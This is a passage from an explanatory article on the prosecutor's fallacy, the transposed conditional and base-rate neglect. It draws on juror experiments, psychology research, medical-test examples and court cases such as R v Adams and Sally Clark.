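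Deliberation may make fallacious arguments more influential. Thompson describes an experiment in which he and Schumann showed 116 mock jurors a four-hour video based on a real California murder trial, with experienced lawyers and a real judge. The defendant's blood matched blood from the scene on markers that 2% of people have. In the closing arguments, some jurors heard the prosecutor's fallacy, some heard the defence attorney's fallacy, some heard both and some heard neither. Each fallacious argument took less than a minute. Another group heard nothing about the match.

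Half the jurors favoured conviction before deliberating, with no significant differences between the groups. They then deliberated in juries of six for up to an hour. Afterwards, 70% of those who had heard only the prosecutor's fallacy voted guilty, compared with between 17% and 30% in the other groups. Those who had heard both arguments were no more likely to convict than those who had heard neither, so the defence's fallacy cancelled the prosecution's. The result comes from few deliberations, since 116 people in five groups make only about four juries per group. Awkwardly, as Thompson points out, the jurors who heard only the prosecutor's fallacy came closest to giving the match its proper weight.

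Both fallacies appear far more common when measured by a different method. In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) gave 541 American adults an account of a sexual assault with either a DNA or a shoeprint match. They asked whether certain statements correctly interpreted the expert's testimony, rather than inferring fallacies from estimates of guilt. Of these adults, 63.6% accepted at least one of two statements that transposed the conditional, and 49.1% accepted a statement expressing the defense attorney's fallacy. The transposed statements concerned the source of the DNA or print rather than guilt.

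These figures probably overstate how often people reason this way. One statement was that there was only one chance in a hundred, or in a million, that the DNA or print came from anyone else. 75% of participants accepted it when their expert had given the chance of a random match in similar words, but only 16% did when the expert had used phrases such as "very strong support". Some people may have recognised the wording without noticing that the meaning had changed. Most participants also did not act as if they were nearly certain, as only 24% of those who read about a DNA match voted to convict. However, some may have accepted the match and still worried about a laboratory error or planted evidence, which both came up in cross-examination.

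These worries also complicate the finding that people underuse a match. Thompson and Schumann's benchmark allowed for coincidence but not for laboratory error or a frame-up. In the murder experiment, a student who thought the laboratory had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a match should have estimated the probability of guilt at about 0.65 instead of 0.92. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely they thought each kind of error was, and used the answers to calculate how much they should have changed their estimates. By this standard, people who marked their estimates on a ready-made scale gave DNA about the right weight and shoeprints too little. People who had to supply their own odds gave the evidence far too little weight. Part of the apparent underuse therefore comes from the way researchers ask the question. But even allowing for a 5% chance of laboratory error, the students'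 average of 0.28 in 1987 was far below 0.65.

Recent work often measures this gap by dividing a person's odds after hearing the evidence by their odds before. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) call this the effective likelihood ratio. In the hair experiment, moving from a probability of 0.25 to 0.63 implies a ratio of about 5, whereas a 2% incidence rate warrants 50. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and concluded that the research does not yet show which way of presenting likelihood ratios people understand best.

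The evidence that explaining likelihood ratios helps lay people interpret them is weak. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed participants videos of expert testimony, some of which explained what a likelihood ratio means. With the explanation, slightly more people gave the evidence exactly its stated weight, but the share whose answers fitted the prosecutor's fallacy was no lower.

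## What the overlapping names mean and where they differ

### Where the names came from

Psychologists had noticed the transposed conditional long before Thompson and Schumann wrote about trials. In 1955, Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen observed that their colleagues tended to equate the probability that a patient with a given diagnosis shows a certain sign with the probability that a patient who shows the sign has the diagnosis. Dawes, Mirels, Gold and colleagues (1993) named the error in the title of their paper, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*. Other psychologists called it the conversion error, the confusion hypothesis or the Fisherian algorithm. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* credits "inverse fallacy" to Jonathan Koehler, who wrote about it in 1996. The mistake is also called "confusion of the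 inverse".

The origin of "transposed conditional" is less clear. Forensic writers often cite a 1981 commentary by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. But according to *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (2016), Stephen Fienberg and Michael Finkelstein attributed the phrase to the statistician Dennis Lindley. In *Avoiding the Transposed Conditional*, Evett (1995) used the example of a cow to explain the error to forensic scientists. If an animal is a cow, the probability that it has four legs is one, but an animal with four legs need not be a cow. Evett warned that lawyers often put the transposed version to witnesses as a question, so an expert can commit the error by agreeing.

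All these names apply to any pair of events. The prosecutor's fallacy, as Thompson and Schumann defined it, is the special case in which someone mistakes the probability of a match given innocence for the probability of innocence given a match. Many writers also use "prosecutor's fallacy" for the general error.

Scientists make the same mistake with p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. People often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them correct, with a method that detects 80% of real effects and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. They will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so the null hypothesis is true in 36% of the positive cases, not 5%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically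 significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of how people interpret such statistics, lists this "inverse probability fallacy" in studies of groups that include academic psychologists and plastic surgery residents. The same mistake can occur in court cases that follow a hospital's investigation of a nurse or doctor whose patients have died unusually often. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) warns against taking the p-value there for the probability that the person is innocent.

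Base-rate neglect is a different kind of error, in which people leave the base rate out of their judgment. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told some participants that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Both sets of participants read the same descriptions of individuals and gave similar probabilities that each was an engineer, although the different proportions should have made their answers very different. In a 1980 paper on the "base-rate fallacy", Maya Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore base rates when they think them less relevant than information about the particular case.

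### Different errors, different answers

A medical test can separate these errors. Suppose that 1% of the women tested have cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it wrongly gives a positive result for 10% of women without cancer. Among 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it. The probability of cancer after a positive result is therefore 8/107, or about 7.5%. The errors give these answers instead:

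| Reasoning | Calculation | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099) | 7.5% |
| Transposed conditional | 0.80 | 80% |
| Complete base-rate neglect | 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) | 89% |
| Prosecutor's fallacy | 1 − 0.10 | 90% |
| Defense attorney's fallacy | unchanged from 0.01 | 1% |

Complete base-rate neglect here means applying Bayes' theorem as if cancer and no cancer were equally likely before the test. Someone who transposes the conditional uses only the detection rate, and someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy uses only the false-positive rate.

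The physician David Eddy found that doctors go badly wrong on problems like this. In *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, Eddy (1982) discussed whether to biopsy a woman with a breast mass. He reported that about 95 out of 100 physicians in an informal sample put the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram at about 75%. Psychologists usually present the problem as routine screening at age forty, with a false-positive rate of 9.6%. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, calculates that the correct answer to this version is 7.8%, while ignoring the base rate gives 89% and transposing gives 80%. The doctors' 75% is closest to transposition but doesn't match it exactly, and an informal sample can't rule out that some of them started from a higher figure and lowered it a little for the base rate.

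The best-known problem in this literature can't be used to distinguish the errors. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness says the cab was Blue. In the version that *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* reproduces, the court tests the witness in similar visibility, and he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Blue ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Green ones for Blue. The probability that the cab was Blue is therefore 12/29, or 41%.

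The usual wrong answer is 80%. A person could reach it by transposing the witness's accuracy, by treating the two colours as equally common, or by subtracting the 20% error rate from one. If the detection rate is a and the false-positive rate is b, the three methods give a, a/(a + b) and 1 − b. These are equal when a + b = 1, which is true here because the witness is equally accurate for both colours. An answer of 80% therefore shows that the person ignored the base rate, but not which method they used.

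It is also hard to tell the errors apart in forensic match cases, because for a rare trait the prosecutor's fallacy gives almost the same answer as assuming that guilt and innocence were equally likely before the match. Hardly any lawyer would transpose the probability of a match given guilt, because if a guilty person is certain to match, this would make everyone who matches certainly guilty, however common the trait.

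### Do people transpose, or ignore base rates?

One way to separate the two explanations is to make the base rates equal, so that ignoring them doesn't change the answer. In a study published in 2002, Mandel and Gaëlle Villejoubert did this with a series of problems, asking 45 people for the probabilities of both the hypothesis and its denial. Suppose, for illustration, that two groups are the same size and that 80% of one and 60% of the other have some trait. A person with the trait has a 57% chance of belonging to the first group and a 43% chance of belonging to the second. Someone who transposes will answer 80% and 60%, which add up to 140% instead of 100%.

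The participants' two probabilities tended to add up to more than 100% when the transposed figures did, and to less when those figures did. Their departures from Bayes' theorem also tracked the transposed figures. Base-rate neglect can't explain these errors, because the base rates were equal, and people who ignored them but otherwise reasoned correctly would still have got the right answers. But the study is small, and it doesn't show how often transposition causes errors when the base rates are unequal.

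*The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism* (2007) reports that people trained to tell the two conditional probabilities apart were less likely to neglect base rates than an untrained group. This suggests that transposition causes at least some of the neglect. In another experiment, Dawes and colleagues had participants judge personality traits and estimate the base rates themselves. Participants equated the two conditional probabilities but didn't judge the traits equally common, as Bayes' theorem would normally require if the probabilities were equal. Since the base rates were their own estimates, participants couldn't have ignored them merely because they distrusted an experimenter's figures.

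It is less certain why people transpose the two probabilities. Villejoubert and Mandel suggested that they sound alike. In *Effects of Temporal and Causal Schemas on Probability Problem Solving*, Gugga and Corter (2014) found that the order of events matters too. They quizzed 123 graduate students who had just studied conditional probability. When a problem stated the probability of an effect given its cause, 66% wrote it down correctly as a conditional probability, but only 36% did when it stated the probability of a cause given its effect. For events that merely followed one another in time, the figures were 75% and 57%. In the forward version of this problem, none of the errors were transpositions, compared with 15 of 29 in the backward version. A juror has to reason backwards in this way, from a match to who left the trace. But the students were translating probabilities given in the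 problem, which is easier than working out a new one.

*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* tested radiologists on results from software that detects possible cancers. Neither base-rate neglect nor the inverse fallacy fully explained their errors.

In a 1996 review, Koehler questioned whether base-rate neglect was as common as psychologists believed. He argued that people almost always give base rates some weight, and give them more weight when they learn the rates from experience or see them as frequencies. For example, Mandel notes that stating the mammography problem in whole numbers of women more than doubled the share of correct answers.

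Koehler also objected to the standard of correctness, because a published base rate need not be the right prior for a particular case. Mandel gives the example of a woman with several known risk factors for breast cancer, who would underestimate her risk if she started from the rate for all women her age. He adds that if people really ignore base rates, psychologists shouldn't assume that those rates represent what people believed beforehand.

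In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1996) separated cases in which a base rate requires a certain probability judgment from those in which it only permits one, a distinction he thought Koehler had missed. In the cab problem, for example, someone who knows nothing else about the city might reasonably start from a 15% probability that the cab was Blue, but someone who knows that Blue cabs do most of the night work should not.

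More recent evidence supports part of Koehler's case. In three experiments, *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* measured people's full range of uncertainty instead of a single estimate. Most people tended to disregard the base rate, though less so when the experimenters made the prior explicit, and individuals differed widely. Base rate neglect therefore seems to be common, but its size depends heavily on the task.

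### The source of the trace and the guilty person

The legal definitions also disagree about what the false probability measures. A DNA match bears most directly on whether the defendant is the source of the trace. He may be the source and still be innocent if he left the trace on an earlier visit or it is otherwise unrelated to the crime.

In R v Doheny and Adams (1996), the English Court of Appeal treated whether the defendant left the stain and whether he was guilty as a single question. It described the prosecutor's fallacy as reasoning that, because one person in a million would match and the defendant does, there is a million-to-one probability that he left the stain and is guilty. The court replied that about 26 men in the United Kingdom would match, so if nothing else were known about the defendant, the probability that he was the criminal would be only 1 in 26.

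In McDaniel v. Brown (2010), the US Supreme Court defined the prosecutor's fallacy as assuming that the probability of a random match equals the probability that the defendant is not the source of the DNA. The court said it is a further error to equate the probability that he is the source with the probability that he is guilty, unless guilt is the only explanation for his DNA being at the crime scene.

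This second step can matter a lot. Suppose a cigarette end outside a burgled shop is 99% likely to be the defendant's, but there is an even chance that the burglar dropped it. If no other evidence implicates the defendant, the probability that he is the burglar is about one half, even though nobody has transposed the conditional. Thompson and Schumann avoided the problem by assuming that identity was the only issue and that a guilty suspect would certainly match. The American definition is clearer for forensic evidence because it doesn't need those assumptions.

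Defence lawyers can also commit the fallacy about the source of a trace. *False Justice and Prosecutors' Fallacies* (2016), a post on a forensic science law blog, discusses the case of Clarence Elkins, whom an Ohio court had convicted of murder and rape. His lawyers had new DNA evidence against another prisoner, Earl Mann. Mann's Y-chromosome profile had not appeared among 4,000 earlier samples, and the lawyers wrote that there was "less than a 1 in 4,000 chance" that the DNA was not his. But the county had about 140,000 men aged 20 to 59, of whom about 35 would be expected to match at that rate. If each man had been equally likely to be the source before the DNA evidence was considered, the probability that it was someone other than Mann would be 34/35. The post still considers Mann almost certainly guilty, because the match was not the only evidence against him. The post also makes an error,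 writing the symbols for the probability that Mann is not the source given a match but describing them as the probability of a match given that he is not the source.

### Objections to the concept

Some statisticians think warnings about the fallacy can discredit sound reasoning. Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, trace the fallacy to a confusion between probability and likelihood. A likelihood measures how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence, and the likelihoods of rival hypotheses need not add up to one. They argue that it is valid to compare likelihoods without a prior. On their view, a lawyer may say that a match is 1,000 times more probable if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent, and that the match favours guilt to that extent.

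The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify the prosecutor's conclusion. In the earlier example with 10,001 suspects, a match favoured guilt by a factor of 1,000, yet the probability of guilt was still only 1/11. A verdict depends on that probability as well as on which hypothesis the evidence favours. *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* uses the same distinction to explain why base-rate neglect is so common. On this account, people who are asked how probable a hypothesis is instead answer how strong the evidence is.

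De Macedo (2008), in *Guilt by Statistical Association*, accepts that transposing is a mistake but argues that its critics overlook legitimate signs of guilt. He criticizes Gigerenzer's analysis of the Wuppertal murder, among others. The figure of 0.027 in that case came from multiplying two blood-group frequencies: 17.3% for the blood under the victim's fingernails, which matched the defendant's, and 15.7% for the blood on his boots, which matched the victim's. But an innocent man's chance of having blood of that type on his boots is lower than 15.7%, because few people have anyone else's blood on their boots. The figure of 0.027 therefore understates the strength of the evidence, although the defendant's alibi cleared him.

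De Macedo's other main example is a rape case, R v Adams, whose defendant is not the Adams of Doheny and Adams. The statistician Peter Donnelly argued that even a match probability of 1 in 20 million would leave the defendant more likely innocent than guilty if there were no other incriminating evidence. If all 60 million people in Britain are equally likely suspects, the probability of guilt is 0.25. De Macedo replies that excluding women and men of the wrong age leaves about 10 million suspects, which raises the probability to about 0.67. The police also had the man's DNA on file, and people on file are more likely than others to offend. If that made him 100 times as likely as the average suspect to be the culprit, the probability of guilt would exceed 0.99.

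The factor of 100 can't hold for a large database. If there is one culprit among 10 million suspects, their prior probabilities must add up to one, so at most 100,000 can each have a probability 100 times the average. With a million suspects on file, the factor could be no more than ten. But even a factor of ten gives a probability of guilt of about 0.95, so De Macedo's argument still holds, and it shows that critics can choose bad priors too. Whether a jury may consider a defendant's criminal record is a separate legal question, and De Macedo points out that jurors may guess at the record anyway.

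People can also reach the prosecutor's figure through mistakes that have little to do with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a prosecutor hears that one person in 1,000 would match and concludes that there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone else does. This is a counting mistake, because among 10,000 other people the chance that at least one matches is over 99.99%. Yet subtracting the mistaken 1 in 1,000 from one gives 99.9%, the same figure that transposing the conditional probabilities gives. The 1987 definition identifies the fallacy by this subtraction, so it covers both mistakes. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* also questions the usual account of transposition. It finds it implausible that people believe the two conditional probabilities are equal, and more plausible that they hear a new figure for one and wrongly revise the other to match.

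Cuellar restates the fallacy as reading the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds. This suits experts who report likelihood ratios, but it also changes which error the name describes. In the cancer example, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.10, or 8. Reading this as odds of 8 to 1 gives a probability of 89%, the same answer as ignoring the base rate completely. The 1987 formula gives 90%, and transposing the detection rate gives 80%. The three answers can differ even more for an unreliable test. If a test detects 30% of cases and has a 10% false positive rate, Cuellar's version gives 75%, the 1987 formula 90% and transposition 30%.

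The restatement also works where no trait has been matched. Cuellar cites the English case of Sally Clark, whose two babies died suddenly. An expert witness squared a 1 in 8,500 chance of one such death to get 1 in 73 million for two, wrongly assuming that the deaths were independent. Even if correct, that figure would have given a likelihood ratio of 73 million in favour of murder, because the probability of two deaths given two murders is 1. The odds of guilt would still depend on how rarely mothers kill two of their babies. If only one mother in 730 million did so, the odds would be 10 to 1 that Clark was innocent.
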